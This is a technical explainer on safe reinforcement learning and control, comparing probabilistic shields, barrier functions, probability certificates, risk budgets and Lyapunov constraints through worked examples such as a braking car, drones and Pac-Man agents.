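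With this fallback, the bound 1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ holds even if the agent sometimes gets stuck, provided that κ is zero and the shield always looks ahead to the end of the run. In the example above, the 5% best-case risk of the first action already included the one-in-ten chance of landing in the bad state and the 50% risk from there. Taking the safest action in that state therefore adds no new risk, and the same argument works at every later step. With κ above zero, each fallback step can add as much as κ to the risk, and with a shorter look-ahead, the agent may run into harm that the shield never counted. A long look-ahead can therefore make the bound apply where it otherwise wouldn't, even if it doesn't improve the bound itself.

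### Judging an action against the safest alternative

The risk of stuck states led some researchers to drop the absolute threshold. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, argue that safety is often relative when outcomes depend on chance. In some states every action is dangerous, and the sensible thing is to take one of the less dangerous ones. Their shield compares the best-case risk σ(*s*, *a*) of an action with that of the safest action in the same state, and allows the action if

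$$\delta\cdot\sigma(s,a)\ \le\ \min_{a'}\,\sigma(s,a')$$

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has an action to take and can always follow the safest policy.

But the shield doesn't limit the risk of the whole plan. If the safest action in some state has a 40% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 will also allow one with an 80% risk. Scarbro and colleagues raise this problem with relative thresholds in general, because even the safest available action may be entirely unsafe.

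The allowance can also compound, because each comparison starts from the state the agent has already reached. Suppose an agent can either end its run now at a risk of 0.1%, or move to a state where the lowest possible risk is 0.2%. Each further move doubles the lowest possible risk again, to 0.4%, then 0.8%, and so on. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows every move because each one only doubles the risk. After ten moves harm is certain, although the agent could have ended its run at the start with a risk of 0.1%.

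Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may cause harm with high probability even though the shield allowed each one. Their experiments suggest that the shield is still useful. In Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, they shielded a learning agent with a look-ahead of ten steps. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With two ghosts the figures were 40% and 4%, and with three ghosts 7% and 1%. With four ghosts, in the largest maze, the agent never won either way, but its average score was much higher with the shield. Jansen and colleagues explain that in the mazes with three or four ghosts, looking ahead ten steps isn't enough to stop the ghosts from eventually surrounding the player.

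Heck and colleagues prove that tuning δ doesn't solve the problem in general. For any limit on the plan's total risk and any δ strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a model in which the shield allows an action that breaks the limit however careful the agent is afterwards. With a limit of 10% and δ = 0.5, for example, the safest action has a risk of 10% and the shield also allows one with a risk of about 14%. An absolute threshold of 10% would have blocked the riskier action. They also construct a model in which the shield blocks an action even though every policy meets the limit, because the safest action there has no risk and any risk is infinitely many times greater than zero.

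For the same reason, the relative shield blocked every risky action in their experiments, where a risk-free policy always existed. They therefore also tested a version that allows each action a fixed amount of risk above that of the safest action, instead of a multiple of it. In a model of a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out, this version blocked none of a greedy agent's actions, and the agent's risk stayed at 47.9% under limits of 1%, 5% and 20%. In the larger of two drone models, an agent that chose its actions at random was almost certain to crash without a shield. The shield cut this risk to 10.1%, still about twice the limit of 5%.

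### Three risks of one in ten

A small example by Heck and colleagues allows an exact comparison of these checks. The agent passes through three states in order. In each of the first two, it can choose a harmless action or a risky one, which causes harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes the agent to the next state. In the third state, its only action causes harm with probability 0.1.

The safest plan takes only the final risk, so it fails with probability 0.1. A plan that also takes one optional risk fails with probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The riskiest plan takes both optional risks and fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. If the limit on the whole plan's failure probability is 0.2, the agent may take either optional risk, but not both.

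An absolute threshold of 0.2 doesn't enforce this, even with a look-ahead that covers the whole run. In the first state, the risky action has a best-case risk of 0.19, since the agent could choose the harmless action next and then face only the final risk. The shield allows it. In the second state, the risky action again has a best-case risk of 0.19, because the calculation no longer counts the risk the agent has already survived. The shield allows it again, and the agent's total risk is 0.271.

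Using the product bound to choose a stricter threshold would leave the agent with no permitted action in the first state, even though a plan with half the permitted risk exists. For a total risk of 0.2 over three steps, λ has to be about 0.072, but every action in that state has a best-case risk of at least 0.1. The table shows the outcome at every possible threshold.

| Absolute threshold λ | What the shield allows | Highest possible risk of the plan |
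|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Nothing | No plan can start |
| From 0.1 to just below 0.19 | Only the harmless actions, then the final risk | 0.1 |
| 0.19 or more | Every action | 0.271 |

With a relative threshold, the shield also allows either both optional risks or neither, because in both of the first two states the risky action has a best-case risk of 0.19 and the harmless one has 0.1. It allows both if δ is at most 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53.

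Jansen and colleagues mention a more conservative check, which assumes that the agent will make the worst possible choices from the next step onward. With a limit of 0.2, this check blocks the risky action in the first state, because the total risk could reach 0.271, and allows the harmless one, after which the total can't exceed 0.19. In the second state it allows the risky action. The plan is now certain to stay within the limit, but the check has ruled out taking the first risk and skipping the second, which is just as safe. With a limit of 0.15, it would block both actions in the first state, even though the safest plan has a risk of only 0.1. Jansen and colleagues warn that such a check may restrict the agent too much or leave it without any action.

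A check can allow either optional risk but not both only if its decision in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first. No threshold computed from the current state alone can do this unless the state records the risk already taken.

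## Barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety score may fall

Setting a threshold on risk requires knowing the probabilities of everything that might happen over many steps. Engineers who build controllers for cars, aircraft and walking robots often use a check that takes less computation. They give every state a score, called a *barrier function*, that is zero at the edge of the region where the system has to stay and positive inside it. They then limit how much of this score the system may lose in one step.

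### The condition without noise

Let *h*(*x*) be the score of state *x*. The check allows an action only if the next state satisfies

$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ \alpha\, h(x_k)$$

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. By the same induction as for exact safe states, the score after *k* steps is at least α*ᵏ* times its starting value, so it never turns negative. With α = 0.9 and a starting score of 10, it may fall to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, getting ever closer to zero without passing it. With α = 0 the next state only has to lie inside the region, and with α = 1 the score may never fall.

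For the car that brakes at 5 m/s², a good score is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, where *d* is the distance to the wall and *v* the speed. A car 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s has a score of 20 m. Over the next second, full braking keeps the score at 20 m and holding speed lowers it to 10 m. With α = 0, the condition is the same as the earlier exact check, so the car need not brake until the last moment. With α = 0.5, the car may hold its speed for one second but must lose at least 2.2 m/s in the next. With α = 0.8, it must lose at least 2.7 m/s in the first second. The car avoids the wall in all three cases, but a higher α requires it to start braking earlier.

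Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, describe how a controller uses the condition. Another program, which may know nothing about safety, proposes an action *u*ₙₒₘ. A *safety filter* then solves

$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(F(x,u))\ \ge\ \alpha\,h(x)$$

where *F*(*x*, *u*) is the state that action *u* leads to. The filter passes an acceptable proposal unchanged and otherwise makes the smallest correction that meets the condition. If the program proposes to hold speed at 30 m and α is 0.8, the filter brakes at 2.7 m/s².

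### Where a valid score comes from

The guarantee requires every state inside the region to have an available action that meets the condition. The plain distance to the wall doesn't satisfy this requirement. With α = 0.5, it would allow the earlier mistake of speeding up from 15 to 20 m/s, because the distance falls only from 47.5 m to 30 m. Even full braking would then more than halve the distance in the next second, so no action would meet the condition. The score *d* − *v*²/10 doesn't have this problem because full braking always leaves it unchanged.

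A general way to find a valid score is to compute how well the best policy could do from each state. If ℓ(*x*) is the present margin, such as the distance to the wall, the *reachability value* is

$$V(x)\ =\ \max_{\pi}\ \min_{k\ge 0}\ \ell(x_k)$$

This is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. It is non-negative exactly in the safe states. The best policy's next action can't lower it, because the smallest margin over the rest of the run can't be less than the smallest margin over the whole run. *V* therefore satisfies the barrier condition for every α up to 1. For the car, *V* is *d* − *v*²/10.

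Most systems have no such formula, so engineers compute *V* backwards over a grid of states. A grid with 100 points for each of six variables has a trillion states.

An alternative is to fix one *backup manoeuvre*, such as full braking, simulate it from the current state, and use the smallest margin along the way as the score. The score is valid because continuing the manoeuvre never lowers it, but it may be too cautious, since a better manoeuvre might exist. If the backup were gentle braking at 2.5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s would need 80 m to stop instead of 40 m, and the filter would treat many safe states as outside the region.

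A *predictive safety filter* searches for a backup plan while the system runs. It approves a proposed action if it finds a short plan that begins with that action, avoids harm, and ends in a state that is certainly safe, such as standing still. It then stores that plan. If it finds no such plan for the next proposed action, the system carries out the rest of the stored one.

A short look-ahead makes this filter cautious rather than dangerous. If it plans three seconds ahead and the proposed action takes the first second, the filter rejects any action that leaves the car moving faster than 10 m/s, because the car couldn't stop in the remaining two seconds. The earlier one-second check let the car into a dead end because it only required that the car hadn't crashed by the end of that second.

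### Adding noise

Gaussian (bell-curve) noise has no maximum size. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that a system exposed to such noise will eventually leave any bounded region, because a large enough disturbance is certain to come. In an extreme example from the 2024 paper, the next state is the action plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the state has to stay between −1 and 1. Even the best action, zero, fails about 32% of the time at each step.

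The useful question is therefore how likely the system is to leave the region within *K* steps. The barrier condition now has to hold on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,h(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\,]\ \ge\ \alpha\,h(x_k)$$

A single run can lose much more of its score than this. To bound the chance that it loses everything, we use a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. A casino gambler's money is an example. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever exceeds a level *L* is at most its starting value divided by *L*. A gambler who starts with €10 and can't borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding more than €100. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on passing €100 and leave with more than €10 on average, which the casino's odds rule out.

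The score *h* tends to stay up, so it has to be turned upside down before Ville's inequality applies. Suppose *h* never exceeds some number *B*, and define

$$W_k\ =\ \alpha^{-K}B\ -\ \alpha^{-k}h(x_k)$$

The minus sign turns a loss of safety into a rise in *W*. The factor α⁻ᵏ cancels the shrinkage that the condition permits, so *W* doesn't rise on average. The first term is large enough to keep *W* from turning negative during the *K* steps. If the system leaves the region, *h* is negative and *W* is above α⁻ᴷ*B*. Dividing the starting value by this level gives

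$$\Pr(\text{exit within } K \text{ steps})\ \le\ \frac{\alpha^{-K}B-h(x_0)}{\alpha^{-K}B}\ =\ 1-\frac{h(x_0)}{B}\,\alpha^{K}$$

If *B* = 1, the starting score is 0.9 and the system takes 50 steps, then α = 0.99 gives a bound of 1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 46%. With α = 1, the bound is 10% for any number of steps.

The first figure is the total risk from a 10% risk at the start followed by a 1% risk at each of 50 steps. Some systems do behave like this. Suppose the score can only jump to 1 or to just below zero, and that it reaches 1 at the first step with probability 0.891 and stays there with probability 0.99 at each further step. The expected score falls by 1% per step, as the condition allows, and about 46% of runs leave the region. So the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

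The 10% figure is hard to obtain because the condition with α = 1 fails at the highest possible score, unless noise has no effect on the score in the safest states. A disturbance there can lower the score but not raise it, so the expected next score is below the present one. In a pendulum example, *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) uses the highest α for which the condition can hold at that score, about 0.998.

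Some researchers instead let the expected score fall by a fixed amount *c* per step. The bound is then 1 − (*h*(*x*₀) − *cK*)/*B*. A system that meets the condition with α = 0.99 and *B* = 1 also meets this one with *c* = 0.01, but the bound after 50 steps is 60% rather than 46%, and it reaches 100% after 90 steps. The proportional condition gives a better bound because it lets the expected score fall less near the edge.

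### The average score is not the score of the average

A controller could save computation by predicting the average next state and computing its score. In the 2023 paper, Cosner and colleagues show that this can break the guarantee. In one of their simulations, a four-legged robot walks along a path 1 m wide. Its score is 0.25 − *y*², where *y* is its distance in metres from the centre line. If the robot is 0.4 m from the centre and its next step will take it to 0.2 m or 0.6 m with equal probability, its average next position is still 0.4 m. The score there is 0.09, so the step passes a check of the average position, but the robot has a 50% chance of leaving the path. The average of the two possible scores is 0.05, below the 0.089 that the condition requires with α = 0.99.

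The error arises for any score that curves downwards. The average of such a score is at most the score of the average state, a result known as *Jensen's inequality*. Cosner and colleagues bound this gap using the curvature of *h* and the variance of the noise, and add a margin to the filter to cover it. They ran 50 simulated walks with each of three controllers: one with the margin, one with an ordinary barrier filter and one with no filter. The controller with the margin left the path least often and by the smallest distances.

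They also simulated 500 runs of a point mass in a square room while a program kept trying to drive it into the right-hand wall. A filter based on the average score caused fewer and smaller violations than one based on the average state. The theoretical bound was far above the observed frequency of violations because Ville's inequality also covers systems that can jump from complete safety to harm in one step, which the point mass could not do.

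### Freedman's inequality

The 2024 paper gets tighter bounds by ruling out large jumps. It uses *Freedman's inequality*, which applies under two assumptions about each step:

- The score never falls more than δ below its expected value.
- The variance of the score, given the present state, is at most σ².

If the average barrier condition also holds, then

$$\Pr(\text{exit within } K \text{ steps})\ \le\ \left(\frac{s}{r+s}\right)^{r+s} e^{\,r},\qquad r=\frac{\alpha^K h(x_0)}{\delta},\quad s=\frac{\sigma^2K}{\delta^2}$$

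Here *r* is the score that should remain after *K* steps, measured in units of the largest surprise, and *s* is the accumulated variance in those units squared. When *r* is large and *s* is small, the system can leave the region only through a long run of unlucky steps.

The table continues the example with *h*(*x*₀) = 0.9, α = 0.99 and 50 steps, and takes δ = 0.1.

| Standard deviation per step (σ) | Ville's bound | Freedman's bound |
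|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46% | 1.3% |
| 0.05 | 46% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 75% |

So Freedman's inequality gives a much tighter bound than Ville's when the noise is small, but can give a looser one when the noise is large. Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is at least as good whenever α*ᴷh*(*x*₀)δ ≥ σ²*K* and α*ᴷh*(*x*₀) is at least about 2.6δ below *B*. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since the second row of the table fails the first of them and Freedman's bound is still tighter there.

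The two inequalities also suit different systems. Freedman's does not need an upper limit on *h*, so the score can be an unbounded quantity such as the distance to an obstacle. But it does need a largest surprise δ, which usually doesn't exist when the noise is Gaussian. Cutting off the tails of the noise to obtain a δ ignores the rare large disturbances that may matter most.

Cosner and colleagues tested the bound on a simple system whose score shrinks by 1% per step and then changes by a random amount of at most 1. They tried three noise distributions, with 1,000 simulated runs of up to 400 steps. A worst-case analysis, which assumes the most harmful disturbance at every step, guarantees only that the score stays above −100 over an unlimited run. Freedman's inequality gives an upper bound on the probability that the score falls to any given level above −100. The simulated frequencies stayed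 below this bound, which was not tight but was much less conservative than the worst-case analysis.

They also ran 5,000 simulated trials of a simplified two-legged robot walking around a circular obstacle. The score was the distance to the obstacle's edge, so Ville's bound didn't apply. Freedman's bound rose smoothly as the disturbances grew, so a designer can accept a little more risk for a more direct route.

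### Changing the shape of the score

Fushimi and colleagues keep Ville's inequality and change the quantity they apply it to. One of their choices is exp(−*ah*), which is close to zero deep inside the region and grows steeply near the edge. If its expected value rises by at most β per step, the probability of leaving the region within *K* steps is at most

$$e^{-a\,h(x_0)}+K\beta$$

This works with Gaussian noise and with scores that have no upper limit. For a pendulum balanced upright over 100 steps, the standard form of Ville's bound was 21.1%. A squared version of the score gave 0.16%, and the exponential version gave 0.10%, almost all of which came from the *K*β term.

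These figures describe different controllers, because each bound has its own condition on the actions and therefore its own filter. A larger *a* can make the first term arbitrarily small, but it also makes the condition harder to meet, because it penalises even a small chance of landing outside the region. So part of the improvement from 21.1% to 0.10% comes from a more accurate estimate of the risk, and part comes from a stricter requirement on the pendulum's motor.

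### A barrier on the probability of safety

All these methods derive a probability from a score such as distance. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) instead proposed using the probability itself as the score. The extended version, *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024), develops the method for control and for learning agents.

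Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a system in state *x* stays in the safe region for the next ten seconds, say, and let 1 − ε be the lowest acceptable value, such as 90%. The controller may choose an action only if

$$\text{expected rate of change of } F\ \ge\ -\gamma\,\bigl(F-(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

where γ is a positive constant. If *F* is 95%, it may fall on average, but only slowly. At 90% it may not fall on average, and below 90% it has to rise. This is the barrier condition in continuous time, with *F* − (1 − ε) in place of *h*.

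By the theorem, if *F* starts above 1 − ε and the condition holds at every moment, the expected value of *F* never falls below 1 − ε. If the expected value dropped to exactly 1 − ε, the right-hand side of the condition, averaged over all the states the system might be in, would be zero, so the expected value couldn't fall any further.

The check is *myopic* (it considers only the immediate future), but the probability it protects covers ten seconds. Computing *F* is the slow part, but it can be done before the run. Wang and colleagues define *F* as either the probability of safety under a particular controller, which simulation can estimate, or the highest probability of safety that any policy could achieve. The second is a reachability value for systems with noise. During the run, the controller needs only the value of *F* and how it changes from state to state. The program that proposes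 actions can be a neural network with no known formula.

#### The experiments

In the main experiment, the state is a single number that starts at 3 and must stay at or above 1, while noise disturbs it and the original controller pushes it towards 0. Wang and colleagues compared their condition with three others that use distance from the edge as the score. The first constrains the average change in the score, the second requires the barrier condition to hold with 90% probability at each moment, and the third constrains the average of the worst outcomes. To test the conditions rather than the original controller, they always took the riskiest action that each condition allowed.

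The expected probability of safety stayed close to 90% with the probability condition but fell well below that with the other conditions, because small risks accumulated. The comparison depends on the settings, since a stricter setting would have made any of the other methods safer.

A second experiment added a trap where, once the state is at or below 1.5, actions have no effect and the system drifts into the unsafe region below 1, so states between 1 and 1.5 are dead ends. The expected probability of safety was about 80% with the probability condition and zero with each of the others. This shows how much a forecast helps, but the other methods used an invalid score. Their score was the distance from 1, which is no better here than distance from the wall was for the car. A score that fell to zero before the trap would have made the comparison fairer.

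The 80% is also below the 90% the settings require. The theorem assumes that the controller can always meet its condition, but no action makes a difference inside the trap.

#### What the 90% covers

The guarantee covers a window that starts at the current moment and moves along with the system, so it is weak over a long run when harm is permanent. Suppose a drone crashes at a constant rate of 0.95% per second, whatever it does. While it is flying, its chance of surviving the next ten seconds is always about 91%. With γ = 1, as in the experiments, and a limit of 90%, it meets the condition at every moment until it crashes, but its chance of surviving 100 seconds is only 39%.

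The theorem is still correct, because it requires the condition to hold in every state the system reaches. A crashed drone can't meet the condition, since its chance of a safe future is zero and no action can raise that chance. If an operator checks the condition only while the drone is flying, the check limits the risk in each ten-second window, but these risks add up over the flight like any other risk per step.

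### Where barrier functions fail

#### Limited actuators

A score is valid only for the brakes, motors or rudders the system actually has. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², but its filter still uses *d* − *v*²/10. At 50 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the score is 10 m. After a second of the hardest possible braking, it is 0.6 m. The car needs 80 m to stop, so it could no longer avoid the wall even when the score was 10 m.

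When no action meets the condition, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Engineers often add a *slack variable*, which lets the filter violate the condition by as little as possible. The car then brakes as hard as it can, which is sensible, but the original guarantee no longer holds.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists the lack of a feasible action among the open problems of barrier methods for learning agents. Another problem is deadlock. If a robot's program steers it straight at a pillar in front of its goal, the smallest safe correction may be to stop. If it stops, the program keeps proposing the same move, so the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal.

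#### Several barriers that conflict

A car may have one barrier function for the wall ahead and another for the truck close behind. Each can be valid by itself, because some action would always avoid that particular harm. But if the first requires braking at 3 m/s² or more and the second allows at most 2 m/s², no action satisfies both.

Fushimi and colleagues simulate a vehicle that has to pass four round obstacles, each with its own barrier, and use the union bound to add up the risks. None of 200 runs left the safe region in 300 steps. The paper reports a bound of 0.30%, but with its settings each obstacle contributes about that much, so the bound for all four is about 1.2%. Adding the bounds is correct as long as the filter can find an action that satisfies every barrier at once, so it doesn't help when the barriers conflict.

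It is safer to build one barrier for all the harms together. Taking the smallest of the separate scores is a start, but the combined score may still be invalid, as it would be if it were the smaller of the distances to the wall and the truck. A single backup manoeuvre that avoids both the wall and the truck would give a valid barrier, as would a reachability value whose margin covers both.

#### Sampling in discrete time

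A digital controller checks the state at intervals, and the discrete-time guarantee covers only the moments when it checks. A drone flying at 20 m/s with one check per second can be in front of a pole at one check and behind it at the next. Its safety score is positive at both checks, even if it flew through the pole.

More frequent checks and a margin solve this. With ten checks per second, the drone is never more than 0.05 seconds from the nearest check, and in that time it travels at most 1 m. If every check requires a distance of at least 1 m, the drone can't hit the pole in between.

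When the interval changes, α has to change too. Fifty steps at α = 0.99 gave a bound of 46%. If the engineer makes the steps ten times shorter and leaves α at 0.99, the same flight takes 500 steps and the bound rises to 99%. To keep the bound at 46%, the engineer has to raise α to about 0.999, which makes the condition on each action stricter.

Discrete time can also make the filter's calculation harder. In continuous time, the condition is often linear in the action, so a computer can find the smallest correction quickly and reliably. In discrete time, the allowed actions may form separate groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A fast optimiser may then return a poor correction, or fail to find an allowed action even when one exists. Researchers often avoid this by choosing a score for which the allowed actions form a single convex set, but that score may exclude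 safe manoeuvres.

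## Carrying a risk budget from one action to the next

A fixed threshold allows the same actions in a given state, however much risk the agent took to get there. The alternative is to give the agent a *risk budget*, the probability of harm that the rest of its plan may incur, and to record what remains of it as part of the state, a technique called *state augmentation*. Checking each action using this enlarged state can limit the risk of the whole run.

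### The construction

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pair every state with a number *q*, the remaining budget. At the start of the run, *q* equals the limit on the whole plan. When the agent proposes an action, it must also name a budget for every state that the action might lead to. The shield accepts the proposal on two conditions:

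- The named budgets, averaged over the possible next states, come to no more than *q*.
- Each named budget is at least the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from that state.

If *q*′(*s*′) is the budget named for the next state *s*′, and β(*s*′) is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching harm from there, the conditions are

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\ \le\ q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s')\ \ge\ \beta(s')$$

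The agent then continues with the budget it set for the state it actually reached. An unsafe state has a β of 1, so the agent must always budget 1 for it. The first condition therefore covers both an action's immediate risk and the risk that remains after it.

A risk budget can go up as well as down. In the earlier example of a stuck state, an action led to a safe state 90% of the time and otherwise to a state with a risk of at least 50%. An agent with a budget of 5% can assign a budget of 0% to the safe state and 50% to the risky one, because the average weighted by probability is 5%. If the agent reaches the risky state, it can still take the safest action there, which an absolute threshold of 5% blocked.

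The second condition prevents stuck states. As long as *q* is at least β(*s*), the agent can take the safest action and name the lowest achievable risk for each next state. This proposal always passes. The agent may also choose between actions at random, and the first condition then applies to the average over its choices.

### Why the total stays within the limit

The proof shows that, for every *n*, an agent in state *s* with budget *q* comes to harm within *n* steps with probability at most *q*.

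The claim holds for *n* = 0 because the agent has come to harm only if *s* is unsafe, in which case *q* is 1. Suppose the claim holds for *n* steps. The agent's next action takes it to some state *s*′ with budget *q*′(*s*′), and from there its probability of harm within *n* more steps is at most *q*′(*s*′). Its probability of harm within *n* + 1 steps is therefore at most the average of the named budgets, which is at most *q* by the first condition. By induction, the claim holds for every *n*. Since the bound doesn't depend on *n*, it also covers a run that never ends.

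For an absolute threshold, Scarbro and colleagues proved a bound, 1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ, that grows with the length of the run. The bound for a risk budget does not grow, because the agent subtracts each risk it takes from a total fixed at the start.

### The three-state example again

In the example with two optional risks of 0.1 and a final unavoidable one, no fixed threshold could enforce a limit of 0.2 while leaving the agent free to take either optional risk. A budget can. If the agent takes the risky action in the first state, it has to budget 1 for the 0.1 chance of harm. That leaves at most

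$$q'\ =\ \frac{0.2-0.1\times 1}{0.9}\ \approx\ 0.111$$

for the second state. Another risky action there would need a budget of 0.19, so the shield refuses it. The harmless action needs only 0.1 and passes.

If the agent takes the harmless action first, it can carry the full budget of 0.2 into the second state. The risky action still needs 0.19, so this time the shield allows it. The agent then enters the third state with about 0.111 left, enough for the final risk of 0.1.

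The shield also lets the agent use the small remainder of its risk budget. After a risky first action, the agent has 0.111 left and needs 0.1, so it may take the second risk with a probability of about 12%, which brings its total risk to exactly 0.2.

Because the limit applies to the whole run, two agents can be in the same second state, facing the same dangers, and get different answers because one of them has already survived a risk that the other did not take.

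### Finding the lowest achievable risk

The shield needs β for every state. Linear programming can compute it exactly but is slow on large models, so programmers usually prefer *value iteration*. They start with an estimate of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. Each pass replaces a state's estimate with the average estimate of its next states, under the action that makes this average lowest. After *k* passes, the estimate is the lowest possible probability of harm within *k* steps. It rises towards β without exceeding it, so stopping early gives an underestimate.

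The error can be enormous. Suppose a drone in some state has a 0.001% chance of crashing at every step, whatever it does, and the flight has no end. It will certainly crash eventually, so β is 1. The first pass estimates β at 0.001%, and if the programmer stops once a pass changes no estimate by more than 0.01%, the calculation ends there. The shield will then let the drone enter this state with a budget of 0.001%. The next step alone uses all of that budget and leaves none for later steps, so the shield blocks every action and the drone is stuck.

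An estimate slightly above β only makes the shield a little too cautious. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use *interval iteration*, which computes a second set of estimates downward from 1 and stops when the two sets are close. They also require that another pass would not raise any upper estimate. This ensures that an agent whose budget equals the estimate always has an action that fits within that budget.

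### What the budget costs the agent

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, when β is exact, the best policy inside the shield performs as well as the best policy that respects the limit. If the estimates of β are slightly too high, the loss in performance approaches zero as the estimates improve, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit. The best safe policy may depend on the agent's history, but the one extra number contains all the relevant information about that history.

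However, the agent has to supply the budgets, and an agent built without the shield in mind doesn't. If the shield sets them instead, a poor guess can block a plan that was within the risk limit. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can avoid this in every model.

The experiments used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in six simulated environments with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six. In two environments, the direct route across a field of lava was too risky, so the agent learned to take a bridge or a detour. It earned almost the full reward but needed much longer than an unshielded agent that went straight across. The shielded agent also outperformed PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two established methods that learn to respect a limit during training, in every environment.

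The largest environment was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, even after the researchers left the coins out of the safety model, which they could do because the coins don't affect where the ghost goes. The shield needs an accurate model of everything that does affect safety, which is a strong assumption outside a game.

### Limits on expected total cost

Some harms come in degrees, such as the number of obstacles a robot drives over. An operator may then limit the expected total harm over the run. If the only possible harm ends the run and counts as 1, this is the same as limiting the probability of harm. In other cases, a plan can stay within the limit on average but do much more harm in some runs. For example, a plan that averages five collisions per run may have none in nineteen runs out of twenty and a hundred in the twentieth.

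Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn such a limit into a separate condition for each state. They borrow the *Lyapunov function* from control theory, where it tracks the energy that a system gradually loses. Here *L*(*x*) is an amount set aside for all the cost still to come from state *x*. It is never negative, and in the starting state it is at most the limit *d*₀. In each state, the policy's action probabilities π(*a* | *x*) must satisfy

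$$d(x)+\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,L(x')\ \le\ L(x)$$

where *d*(*x*) is the cost of being in state *x*. In words, the amount set aside must cover the present cost plus the average amount needed in the next state.

If the policy meets this condition everywhere, the cost so far plus the amount still set aside can't rise on average. This sum starts at no more than *d*₀, and the amount set aside is never negative, so the expected total cost is at most *d*₀. The condition is linear in the action probabilities, so solving a small linear program in each state gives the best allowed mixture of actions.

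*L* fixes the risk budget for every state in advance, so the agent doesn't have to carry one from action to action. But someone must decide beforehand where the agent may take risks. In the three-state example, with harm counted as 1 and a limit of 0.2, setting *L* to 0.111 in the second state allows the first optional risk and rules out all but a small probability of the second. Setting it to 0.19 allows the second and rules out all but a small probability of the first. Both settings are safe, but neither lets the agent decide during the run which risk to take.

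#### Choosing the amounts

To construct *L*, Chow and colleagues start from a *baseline policy* that already respects the limit, such as the one with the lowest expected cost. The difference between the limit and the baseline's expected cost is slack that a better policy can use. Suppose the limit is 5, the baseline has an expected cost of 2, and a run lasts 60 steps on average. Spreading the slack evenly gives 3/60, or 0.05 per step. In each state, the new policy may then choose actions whose cost, measured with *L*, exceeds the baseline's by up to 0.05.

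They also consider choosing the allowances to maximize their sum over all states. This gives all the slack to the state that the baseline visits least often. If the baseline visits that state once in a hundred runs, its allowance is 3/0.01 = 300 and every other state gets none. A large sum is therefore a doubtful measure of freedom, because the agent gains most of its freedom in a state it rarely visits. Their learning algorithms use the even split.

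The new policy can then serve as the next baseline. Every policy in this sequence stays within the limit and performs at least as well as the one before, but the sequence may stop short of the best safe policy. Chow and colleagues prove that, with a suitable *L*, an optimal policy satisfies the local conditions if the baseline is close enough to it. Checking whether the baseline is close enough requires a good estimate of its distance from an optimal policy that is still unknown.

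In one test, a robot had to reach a destination quickly on a grid of 625 cells while driving over at most five obstacles on average. At each move, it had a 5% chance of slipping to a random neighbouring cell. The method's policy-iteration algorithm found safe and efficient routes at every density of obstacles tested. Two older methods that replace the overall limit with stricter local ones were also safe, but they hardly improved on the initial cautious policy. The common *Lagrangian* method, which reduces the reward each time the robot drives over an obstacle, found good routes but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser.

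In further tests, agents started from a random policy and learned without a model, some of them from images of the map. Once the Lyapunov-based algorithms had found a safe policy, all their later policies remained safe.

### ProSh, a budget without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) combines a carried budget with a limit on expected cost, without a model of the environment. Its algorithm, ProSh, trains a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the lowest possible future cost after each action. The agent proposes probabilities for its actions and a budget for each one. The shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate. If the average budget is then too high for the agent's current budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. For example, if the agent has a budget of 3, its proposal needs 5 and the safest action needs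 1, the shield follows the proposal with probability one half and otherwise takes the safest action (ignoring the discount that ProSh applies to future costs).

Without a model, the agent can't list the possible next states and set a budget for each, so ProSh carries the surplus forward. If the agent budgeted 2 more than the critic's estimate for an action, it has 2 more than the estimate for whichever state it reaches. It therefore can't save its surplus for the states where extra risk would help most. The proof that shielding preserves the best policy covers only deterministic environments, where each action has one possible outcome. For other environments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning a function that shows where risk is most worthwhile.

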